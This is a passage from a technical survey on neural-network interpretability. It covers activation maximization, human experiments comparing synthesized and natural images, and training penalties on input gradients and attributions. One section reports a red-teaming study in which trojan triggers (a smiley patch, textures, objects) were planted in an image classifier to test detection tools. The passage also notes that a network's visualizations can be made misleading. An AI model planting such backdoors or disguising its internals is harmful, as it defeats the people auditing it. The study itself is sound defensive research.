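$$a(e') - a(e) \approx (e' - e)\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial e}$$

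A ten-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 500,000 possible single-token replacements, and one backward pass ranks them all by their estimated effect on the activation. But the estimate is linear and can be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing a token, so the search has to run the model on the most promising candidates to find which ones raise the activation. As with images, the search also needs a prior, because a string of tokens can activate a unit strongly without being a sentence anyone would write.

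A common alternative is to search existing text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes two methods of doing this to explain features in language models. One selects the texts that activate a feature most strongly and marks each token with its activation on a scale such as 0 to 10. The other stores the 1,000 highest activations and samples 15 of them, which should give more variety than taking only the top few. Every example is real text, so no prior can distort it. But the examples can't show how a feature responds to anything missing from the collection, and they will also contain details that merely accompany the real cause of the activation.

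Neuroscientists use activation maximization to find pictures that excite parts of the brain. They can't differentiate a brain, so they fit a model that predicts its responses from the activations of an image network, then follow that model's gradient. Earlier studies did this for neurons in macaques. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) extends the approach to human brain scans, with pictures for single voxels (the small volumes a scanner measures) and for whole regions. A picture that excites the model might not excite the brain, because the two can respond alike to photographs and differently to other images. Researchers can check by showing the picture to the subject and measuring the response. The paper reports that its pictures did modulate activity across the visual system.

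## Experiments on what synthesized images tell people

Researchers often choose the settings for activation maximization by eye, so a clear picture is weak evidence that anyone has understood the unit. A better test is whether the picture helps people predict the unit's response to something new. Usually, a participant sees reference images that explain one unit, then two new photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant has to say which is which, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

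The score means little without a comparison. The simplest alternative to a synthesized image is a photograph from the data set that strongly activates the unit, called a natural example. Finding one requires no optimization or image prior.

### Synthesized pictures against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network. They used channels of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, and synthesized the pictures with the method of *Feature Visualization*. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. Their accuracy was as follows:

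| Reference images | Synthesized | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| The same, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strongly activating image only | 64% | 73% |

Accuracy was close to chance without reference images, so the synthesized pictures helped, but photographs helped more. Participants who saw photographs also answered faster and with more confidence. The size of the gap is uncertain because accuracy with synthesized pictures differed by ten points between the two experiments.

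Experts did no better than lay people. Channels the group had picked for their clear pictures gave slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. This offers some reassurance that the hand-picked pictures in publications are representative, although an experiment this small could easily miss a modest difference.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test pictures are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defend this kind of test because people mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs, which seems right. But if a channel responds to fur, its top photographs may all show dogs, and a participant can pick the test photograph with a dog in it without learning whether the fur or the eyes matter. Supporters of synthesized pictures expected them to be better at separating the cause of a response from the things that usually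 accompany it.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that expectation in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who has learned that the channel responds to eyes should choose the copy where the eyes are still visible.

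The study recruited 323 people online and assigned 50 to each of five conditions. Participants were right 60% of the time with no reference images and 67% of the time with synthesized images. Accuracy was between 66% and 67% with natural examples, with a mixture of natural and synthesized images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Two simple rules that use no reference images, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, were right 63% of the time.

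This is good evidence against a large advantage for synthesized pictures. It is weaker evidence that all the explanations are equally informative, because the task may be too hard to reveal differences between them. Even the two researchers who designed it did only 1 to 6 points better than the other participants. The blurred photographs, which show which patch matters in each example, didn't help any more than the other explanations. Accuracy also tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation, so some pairs were probably almost impossible to answer.

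Fel and colleagues later used a similar occlusion task to evaluate MACO, their method for deeper networks. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), all the reference images in the study were synthesized, so it can compare synthesis methods but can't show whether any of them improves on photographs.

### Larger and newer models

Both early studies used one old network, and larger models might have units that are easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph test on nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on one million to 400 million pictures. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

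Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret. With natural examples, accuracy was around 80% for every model, and the newest architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Synthesized pictures were less helpful than photographs for every model the group tried them on. The group left out the vision transformers because it knew of no generally accepted way to synthesize pictures for them. Adversarial training made the synthesized pictures for one network, ResNet-50, considerably more useful, though still far less useful than photographs.

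The comparison of synthesized images may have favored GoogLeNet, because researchers had developed the method mostly on that network. The group automatically adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each model, but could not revisit all the other choices.

They also made the test slightly harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones near the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. These still activate the unit strongly, but in a collection of 1.2 million photographs, 12,000 would activate it more. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthesized pictures and also dropped sharply with natural examples. The researchers expected the units to behave similarly at this lower level, because activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of a separate group of pictures there. People had evidently learned to recognize little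 beyond the extreme cases.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about scale in current models. It compared two vision transformers trained on labelled pictures with four foundation models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP), which are trained on broad data for many uses. It tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. The 377 participants had to predict where in a new picture a feature would be active, or describe what the feature represents. The foundation models were consistently harder to interpret than labelled-data models of the same size, and interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark the study examined. The choice of single units therefore can't fully explain the 2023 result. But the study compared models, so it doesn't isolate the value of synthesized pictures.

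Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that earlier methods, including MACO, still fill the pictures for newer networks with repeated patterns. Their method adjusts the picture until the activations it produces inside the network are distributed like those for real photographs, instead of maximizing the activation. They report that people found the results more understandable. For a class output, the real photographs are a random selection from that class, so a "lawn mower" picture may contain grass because the photographs do, whether or not the output responds to grass. For units inside the network, the method reduces this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, but the picture then depends on the accuracy of the attribution method used to estimate relevance.

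Other recent work relies on people's opinion of the pictures. In *DEXTER* (2025), which makes its pictures with a modern image generator, 100 online participants judged how well the explanations matched what the classifier attended to. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) synthesizes pictures for features inside image generators and evaluates them by eye, citing the lack of an accepted measure of human interpretability. The prediction test is an alternative, and a picture that looks plausible can do badly on it.

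### Finding a planted association

Natural examples can show only what the collection contains, so synthesized pictures might be most useful for finding faults that the available data don't reveal. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this by planting 12 faults in a ResNet-50. Each fault, called a trojan, links a trigger to a wrong label. Four triggers were small patches added to a picture, such as a smiley face that makes the network label it "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as a jellybean texture. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which might make the network label a photograph "cicada".

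The group compared nine ways of synthesizing or searching for triggers. For each method, 100 people saw the resulting pictures and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

None of the methods enabled people to identify the triggers more than half the time on average. Four did best:

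- *Maximizing the output for the wrong label, with a small network drawing the picture.* The search adjusts the small network's weights instead of the pixels.
- *Robust feature-level adversaries, in two versions.* These use an image generator to make a patch that causes the wrong label when pasted into photographs.
- *SNAFUE.* This method looks for real pictures that resemble such patches and keeps those that fool the classifier most effectively.

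The frequency-space method of *Feature Visualization* was among the worst. It maximized the same output of the same network as the first method in the list, so the difference in results must come from how the search represents the picture. Someone who had tried only the frequency-space method could have concluded that there was nothing to find in the network.

Pictures of internal units that strongly affect the wrong label were also less useful than pictures of the output itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network detects a trigger through several units together, each of which also responds to irrelevant things. Combining all nine methods gave the best result, though not by a significant margin. No method helped people find the style triggers. Most of the 16 saliency methods that the group tried struggled to beat an edge detector at marking a patch, even on pictures that contained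 it.

These results probably overstate how well the methods would work on a real fault. Participants only had to recognize the trigger in a list, which an engineer would not have. Planted associations also tend to be unusually strong, as Casper and colleagues point out. However, the study used only 12 triggers, and the wording of a survey can affect the answers. A competition on the same benchmark produced a new record, but Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, still describe helping people find trojans reliably as challenging.

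### Different activations on the way to the same answer

A synthesized picture and a photograph can both score highly for "cat" for different reasons. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how GoogLeNet processes the two. They synthesized pictures for its class outputs, where the intended meaning of each unit is known, and recorded the activations in every layer. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for a synthesized picture and those for photographs of the same class.

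They rescaled the correlations so that 0 is the average for two photographs of different classes and 1 is the average for two photographs of the same class. For example, if these averages are 0.3 and 0.5 in some layer, a correlation of 0.32 between synthesized cats and photographed cats becomes 0.1.

The values were close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, where a synthesized cat was about as similar to a photograph of a pizza as to one of a cat. The values rose only in the last third. This rise does not prove that the network used the same features, because the search had optimized the picture for the final output.

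Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthesized pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. This conclusion calls for some caution because a good explanation should differ from photographs in some ways. For example, photographs of airplanes often share a blue sky, which a picture showing only what matters might leave out. Such omissions would lower the similarity, but they seem unlikely to account for values near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects. The comparison also covers only one synthesis method and one old network, so newer methods could do better.

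The same work shows that someone with access to a network can make its synthesized pictures misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs.

### What a maximum leaves open

Even a perfect search finds only where a unit's activation is highest, not how the activation varies elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues formalize this limit for functions whose features and output all lie between 0 and 1. They ask whether a user who knows the inputs with the highest and lowest outputs, along with both output values, can predict the output for any other input.

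| What the user knows about the function | Can predict the output, even approximately | Can tell whether the output is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | no | no |
| It is piecewise linear, always increasing or decreasing, or convex | no | no |
| There is a known limit on how fast it changes | no | only if the limit is low |
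| It is linear, with several features | no | no |
| It is linear, with one feature | yes | yes |
| It is constant | yes | yes |

A "no" means no rule is guaranteed to work for every function of that kind. Guessing halfway between the minimum and maximum is never wrong by more than half the range, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for these functions.

The functions $x$ and $x^{10}$ show why. Between 0 and 1, both have their minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x=1$. At $x=0.8$, the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11, so one is near its maximum and the other near its minimum. Knowing that a function is convex and increasing doesn't help, because both functions are.

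When each feature is limited separately to the range 0 to 1, the linear functions $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ are both lowest at $(0,0)$ and highest at $(1,1)$, even though their outputs at $(1,0)$ are 0.9 and 0.1. If the search instead fixes the length of the input, as Erhan and colleagues did, the inputs that maximize the two functions point in different directions, $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, which distinguishes them. No such constraint works for nonlinear functions in general, because the position of a peak doesn't determine how quickly the output falls away from it.

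The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed for any function, and real units are not the worst case. People who saw synthesized images predicted GoogLeNet's responses well above chance, because they also know what photographs look like and which features are plausible. But their accuracy on ResNet-50 fell almost to chance when the test photographs produced slightly less extreme responses, as one would expect if the images show what activates a unit most but little about how its response falls off from there.

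### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of the method can reply that they meant a synthesized picture only to suggest a hypothesis about what a unit does, which one then checks on real inputs. *Feature Visualization* warned that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues largely agree, and recommend using the pictures to explore but not to confirm, and always alongside examples from the data.

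An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems draws on experimental psychology to argue for this division. Adjusting the procedure until the pictures look meaningful is like trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. It is a legitimate way to get ideas, but the outcome can't also serve as evidence that units learn meaningful features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues for the same order, from observation to hypothesis to controlled experiment, and tests a feature by suppressing it inside the model.

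The reply answers the theorem and the comparison of layers well, since a check on real inputs can expose a wrong hypothesis wherever it came from. It answers the experiments on people less well, because a source of hypotheses should produce good ones, and for ordinary units natural examples produce better ones and take less work. The case for synthesized pictures is stronger when the data lack the relevant feature, as with the smiley-face patch, which no ordinary photograph contains. SNAFUE comes close to automating the defenders' procedure, because it uses synthesized patches to find candidates among real images and tests them on the classifier. It was one of the best methods, but people still missed the trigger at least half the time.

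Testing hypotheses about a network can't reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. The style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of images, yet no method led people to them, so a set of harmless-looking synthesized images is little evidence that a network has no fault.

The check also needs enough inputs. The fork trigger changed the label in only 30.8% of cases, so an engineer who correctly suspected forks but tried only one photograph with a fork would probably have rejected the idea. With ten photographs, the chance of seeing no effect falls to about 2.5% if the cases are independent.

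## Adding explanations to the training loss

If a model's input gradient is large on a shortcut, such as a hospital's tag in an X-ray, an engineer can retrain the model with a loss that penalizes large gradients there. This works because the input gradient is a function of the weights. For $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ it is $(w_1, w_2)$, and in a deep network it combines the weights of all the layers. A training algorithm can therefore differentiate it with respect to the weights and adjust them to make it smaller.

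### Double backpropagation

Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, named this technique double backpropagation. They wanted small changes in the input to leave the output almost unchanged, and had no particular feature in mind. The classical form adds the squared length of the loss gradient to the loss $\ell$:

$$\ell + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2^2$$

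*Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992) reported significantly better results on new data, especially for architectures that already performed very well. The penalty also produced smaller weights. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), the 1992 experiments were limited to three-layer networks partly because the derivatives had to be worked out by hand. Software now computes these derivatives automatically. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applies the same penalty with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, to make networks more resistant to adversarial changes.

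### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) applied the penalty to particular features. One of its motivating cases was a model that other researchers had trained to prioritize pneumonia patients. The model had learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, because those in its training data had received better care. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not expose this mistake, since those records would show the same pattern.

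Their loss has three terms:

$$L = \underbrace{\sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log P_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log P_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \lambda_2\underbrace{\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

Here $P_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives class $k$ for case $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\theta_i$ are the weights. The mask $A$ is a table of zeros and ones, in which $A_{nd} = 1$ marks feature $d$ as irrelevant for case $n$. A row of zeros removes the penalty for that case, so a user does not have to annotate every case.

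Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because a relevant feature's gradient can rightly be small far from the boundary between two classes, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. The mask also doesn't specify in which direction a feature should affect the prediction. If a doctor marked asthma as irrelevant, the model would stop treating it as protective, but it still wouldn't learn that asthma raises the risk. Ross and colleagues suggest signed annotations as a future extension.

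The penalty uses the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes. With two classes and a logit $z$, this sum is $\log p + \log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$. If $x_2$ is the irrelevant feature, the penalty for one case is therefore

$$\left((1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_2}\right)^2$$

For the model $z = 2x_1 - x_2$, the derivative of the logit with respect to $x_2$ is always −1. The penalty nevertheless depends on the prediction, as it does for most of the outputs one might differentiate:

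| Output that the penalty differentiates | $z = 0$, $p = 0.5$ | $z = 1$, $p = 0.73$ | $z = 5$, $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit $z$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability $p$ | 0.063 | 0.039 | 0.00004 |
| Loss for a case with a positive label | 0.25 | 0.072 | 0.00004 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | 0 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

The weight on $x_2$ is the same in every cell. Penalties on the probability or the loss are nearly 0 for confident, correct predictions, which make up most of the data late in training. The penalty on the sum of log-probabilities is instead exactly 0 at $p = 0.5$. Ross and colleagues report that penalizing log-probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class.

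### One training step

A training step with the penalty has five stages:

1. The forward pass runs a batch of cases through the network and computes the ordinary loss.
2. A backward pass computes the input gradient, and the software keeps a record of this calculation.
3. The program multiplies the gradient by the mask, squares the entries and adds them up to get the penalty.
4. The second differentiation computes the derivative of the penalty with respect to every weight, passing back through the calculation in stage 2 and then through the one in stage 1.
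5. The training algorithm adds this derivative, times $\lambda_1$, to the derivative of the ordinary loss and updates the weights.

Take the model $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with weights $(2, -1)$, the input $(1, 1)$, a positive label and $\lambda_1 = 1$. The logit is 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31 and the penalty is 0.21. The derivatives are:

| | With respect to $w_1$ | With respect to $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
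| Ordinary loss | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Penalty | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Total | 0.09 | −0.33 |

A step of size 0.1 against the total gradient changes the weights to about $(1.99, -0.97)$. The weight on $x_2$ shrinks, as intended, but mostly because of the ordinary loss. The penalty's derivative is about six times larger in magnitude for $w_1$, the weight of the *relevant* feature, than for $w_2$, because a smaller $w_1$ moves $p$ towards 0.5 and so reduces the factor $(1-2p)^2$. Over many steps the ordinary loss counteracts this, since it is lower for confident correct predictions. A penalty on the derivative of the logit would be $w_2^2$, with derivatives 0 and −2, so it would act only on $w_2$.

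*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) calculates the extra computation by counting how often a training step applies a layer's weights, forwards or backwards. For a network with $L$ layers, ordinary training takes $2L-1$ of these operations and classical double backpropagation takes $4L-1$. A penalty on a gradient other than that of the loss generally takes $5L-2$, because the two calculations share less work. With ten layers, the counts are 19, 39 and 48. Penalizing the gradients of all the outputs separately takes many more, about 309 for ten layers and ten classes, although Etmann gives a method for ReLU networks that reduces this to 219.

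The second differentiation also needs the stored results of both earlier passes, which more than doubles the memory. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids the second differentiation when the penalty is on the length of the whole gradient. It computes the gradient's direction, treats it as fixed, and estimates the length from the difference between the losses at two nearby inputs. This was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST digits and about 50% faster on networks sized for CIFAR-10 photographs.

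### What ReLU does to the second differentiation

The derivative of a ReLU is 0 or 1, and small changes in the weights do not affect it except at the switching point. The second differentiation therefore treats the set of active units as fixed.

The small network from the first section shows the effect. Its first unit contributes $v\,\text{ReLU}(b + wx_1)$ to the score, with $v = -3$, $b = 1$ and $w = -1$. Suppose $x_1$ is irrelevant and we penalize the squared derivative of the score with respect to it. At $x_1 = 0.5$ the unit is active, the derivative is $vw = 3$, and the penalty is $v^2w^2 = 9$. The derivative of the penalty is −6 with respect to $v$ and −18 with respect to $w$, so training shrinks both weights towards zero. The penalty's derivative with respect to the bias $b$ is 0, even though lowering $b$ from 1 to 0.4 would switch the unit off at this input and reduce the penalty to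 0. Training can't find this solution by following the penalty's derivative, because the derivative doesn't include the effect of switching a unit off.

At $x_1 = 2$ the unit is inactive, so the penalty and all its derivatives are 0, even though $x_1$ still affects the score elsewhere. Training then depends on cases where the unit is active to reduce the weights.

Etmann proves that a penalty on a score's derivative gives the biases of a ReLU network no gradient. With the log-probabilities that Ross and colleagues use, the biases do get a gradient, but only because they affect the value of $p$. The penalty also jumps whenever a change in the weights switches a unit on or off. For a small network fitted to a sine curve, Etmann found that these jumps were clearly visible for a single input but almost smoothed out in an average over 256 inputs. This smoothing makes training more stable, but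 the biases still get no gradient from a penalty on a score's derivative, because that gradient is zero for every input.

### Decoys and alternative explanations

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on data in which a misleading feature predicts the label. They used a network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units and usually set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000.

In Decoy MNIST, every picture of a digit has a grey 4-by-4-pixel square in a random corner. The digit determines the shade of the square in the training pictures, but the shade is random in the test pictures. Without the penalty, the network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. With the squares marked as irrelevant in the training pictures, its test accuracy was 96%, the same as this architecture achieves on ordinary MNIST.

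Their Iris-Cancer data set joins rows from a table of tumour measurements to rows from the iris table, so that the four flower measurements help to predict the diagnosis. The ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random splits of the data, but only 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test cases. A network trained with those four features marked was almost equally accurate with and without them.

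Accuracy on the altered test cases is stronger evidence than a tidier heatmap would be, because it measures behaviour without using the gradient. But the conditions were favourable, since the researchers had built the shortcuts themselves and could mark them exactly. Marking shortcuts is harder when features have no individual meaning. The researchers also didn't compare the penalty with simpler remedies, such as giving the squares random shades during training. They argue that the penalty, unlike these remedies, doesn't require a suitable way of altering each kind of data.

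A third data set consists of 5-by-5-pixel colour pictures in two classes, which two rules separate equally well. In one class the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ, while neither is true in the other class. The ordinary network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated pictures, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated pictures. Annotation can also reduce the amount of data needed. When all pixels except the corners were marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 pictures, compared with almost 10,000 without annotation.

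When nobody knows which features are misleading, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called find-another-explanation:

1. Train a network without a mask.
2. For each case, mark every feature whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new network with these features penalized.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

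On the colour pictures, the first two networks each learned one of the two rules, and the third did no better than chance because no rule was left. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the normal test accuracy, although the last network in the series began to use the grey squares again in some cases. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy than the first.

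Someone still has to choose among the networks, and the usual criterion, accuracy on held-out data, would favour the wrong one if those data contain the same shortcut. For the same reason, Ross and colleagues don't recommend using held-out accuracy to set $\lambda_1$. They advise raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger $\lambda_1$, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

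*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) suggests extending the approach to other explanations, such as sparse gradients, second derivatives and decision trees that approximate the model.

### Penalizing attributions

A gradient penalty has the same weakness as a gradient explanation when the output is saturated. For $f = \min(1, x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, the gradient is zero, so marking $x_2$ as irrelevant produces no penalty. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore penalize a relative of integrated gradients. Their method, expected gradients, replaces the single baseline with random cases $x'$ from the training data:

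$$EG_i(x) = \mathbb E_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the data consist of $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in equal numbers, the attribution to $x_2$ at $(1,1)$ is 0.5 for the first baseline and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.25. A penalty on this attribution does give the weights a signal.

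Integrated gradients would need tens or hundreds of gradients per case at every training step. Erion and colleagues found that one random pair of $x'$ and $\alpha$ per case is enough, because the errors average out over many steps. But one draw is a poor estimate, and squaring it changes what the penalty measures. In the example, a draw is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so the squared draws average 0.25, while the square of the true attribution is 0.0625. The one-draw penalty therefore also penalizes variation in the gradient along the path. This may be useful, since positive and negative values can't cancel.

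Erion and colleagues call any penalty on attributions an attribution prior, and theirs don't require anyone to mark features. One penalizes differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, another does the same for related genes, and a third encourages the model to rely on few features. They report that the gene penalty improved predictions of how cancer cells respond to drugs, and that the third penalty helped to predict patients' deaths from limited data.

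On CIFAR-10, the pixel penalty made the maps smoother and more than doubled accuracy on pictures with heavy added noise. A similar penalty on plain gradients did not have this effect. But the pixel penalty also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 93% to 85%. The researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. When they allowed an accuracy loss of only 1%, the gain in robustness was modest.

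Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, avoid the second differentiation by using contextual decomposition, which runs alongside the forward pass and splits each layer's activations into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen group of features and a remainder $\gamma$. At the last layer, $\beta + \gamma$ equals the class scores. The penalty is the absolute difference between $\beta$ and a target, usually zero, and ordinary backpropagation is enough to reduce it. Since $\beta$ measures a contribution, it can also miss the model's dependence on a feature. For $z = 2x_1 - x_2$, the part that comes from $x_2$ is $-x_2$, which is zero whenever $x_2$ is zero, whatever its weight.

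Their main test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them, and no malignant lesion did, so a network could learn that a patch means "benign". A program found the patches by their colour, which saved marking them by hand, and the researchers penalized any contribution from them. The areas under the curve, averaged over three runs, were:

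| Training | Test photographs without patches | All test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, without the patched training photographs | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The contextual decomposition penalty was only 0.01 better than leaving out the patched photographs, which takes no special method. The test also can't measure the most dangerous mistake, calling a malignant lesion benign because it has a patch, since no photograph in the data shows a malignant lesion with a patch.

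Rieger and colleagues' comparison is too limited to establish the conclusion they draw from the third row, that penalizing gradients impedes learning. The gradient penalty needed so much memory that they could use only 16 photographs per batch, and larger learning rates made the calculation break down, so they tried few settings. The result is better evidence that double backpropagation is awkward to use in large networks. Erion and colleagues report that another method, expected gradients, often trains faster than contextual decomposition. Rieger's group had left it out as too slow, which Erion and colleagues attribute to errors in the group's reimplementation.

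### Saliency guided training and a recent successor

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, use the gradient to choose which features to remove during training. At each step they compute the input gradient, replace the features with the smallest gradients by random values, and run the network again on the altered case. The loss is

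$$\mathcal L\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered case and $D_{KL}$ measures how far its class probabilities differ from the original ones. The network thus learns to ignore features that already had small gradients. It needs no annotations and no second differentiation, because the gradient only selects the features. The price on CIFAR-10 was 75 seconds instead of 24 for each pass through the data, and twice the memory.

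The results depend on the architecture. On artificial time series, Ismail and colleagues compared six attribution methods on two measures of how well they find the informative features. The new training improved 11 of the 12 results for a convolutional network but worsened 9 of the 12 for a transformer. On film reviews, the gradients became somewhat more faithful: removing the words with the largest gradients lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.240 after the new training, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training.

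This training does not stop a model from relying on shortcuts. In Decoy MNIST, the grey square would have a large gradient, so the procedure would tend to keep the square and could remove parts of the digit.

Researchers have since built explanations into the training of language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. The model learns to handle missing tokens because it is trained to restore randomly hidden ones. Researchers can therefore remove a token to test its effect without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. A module before the output layer also splits each possible token's score exactly into contributions from human-understandable concepts and a remainder. Because this explanation is part of the computation, training doesn't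 have to rely on a penalty on input gradients.

Guide Labs reports average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and says the overhead of the added structure stays small and fixed as models grow. These are the company's own measurements. Even when the score is divided exactly among the concepts, their names may not describe what they contribute.

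### Penalizing the highest response

One can also build a penalty from activation maximization. Instead of penalizing the slope at the training cases, it penalizes the highest response that a search can find:

$$R(\theta) = \max_{x \in \mathcal X}\; a_\theta(x)$$

Here $a_\theta(x)$ is the activation or score being penalized, and $\mathcal X$ is the set of inputs the search may use. In each training step, an inner search changes the input to raise $a_\theta(x)$, and an outer update changes the weights to lower it.

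The weights affect $R$ in two ways, by changing the response at the best input $x^*$ and by changing which input is best. The second effect vanishes for a small change in the weights, because near a maximum a small shift in the input hardly alters the response. The derivative is therefore

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial a_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\bigg|_{x = x^*}$$

The program can treat $x^*$ as an ordinary training case and backpropagate once, without differentiating the search. This requires that $x^*$ is the only maximizer and that $\mathcal X$ does not depend on the weights. In the earlier linear example, with the objective $w\cdot x - 0.5\|x\|^2$, the best input is $w$. The derivative of the maximum with respect to the weights is also $w$, so the update shrinks both weights by the same proportion. For a linear model, this penalty is equivalent to penalizing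 the squared weights.

To target a shortcut, the search can vary only the irrelevant features to find the largest effect on the score. In the small ReLU network at $(2, 0.5)$, the gradient penalty for $x_1$ was zero. A search over $x_1$ from 0 to 2 finds that the score falls from 3.5 to 0.5 at $x_1 = 0$, which gives a penalty of 3. The derivative of this penalty with respect to the first unit's bias is also 3, so it provides a training signal for the bias, which the gradient penalty did not. But a search that starts at $x_1 = 2$ and follows the gradient never moves, because the gradient there is zero. The search has to try several starting points, and if it finds only a lower peak, the penalty underestimates the maximum effect.

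The computation required also grows with the length of the search. Twenty steps add twenty forward and backward passes to every update, and activation maximization can take thousands of steps. For pictures, $\mathcal X$ would need an image prior as well, or training would mostly suppress responses to noise.

Researchers already use methods similar to this penalty. Adversarial training has the same inner and outer steps, except that its search maximizes the *loss* within a small distance of each training case. Etmann describes a penalty on the largest output change that the derivatives at an input predict for any step of a fixed length. A step in a random direction gives a lower bound on this maximum, and repeated multiplication by the matrix of derivatives, called power iteration, improves the estimate. This search uses only the derivatives at the given input, so, like the plain gradient,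 it can miss responses beyond the next ReLU border.

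## What a low explanation penalty does and does not show

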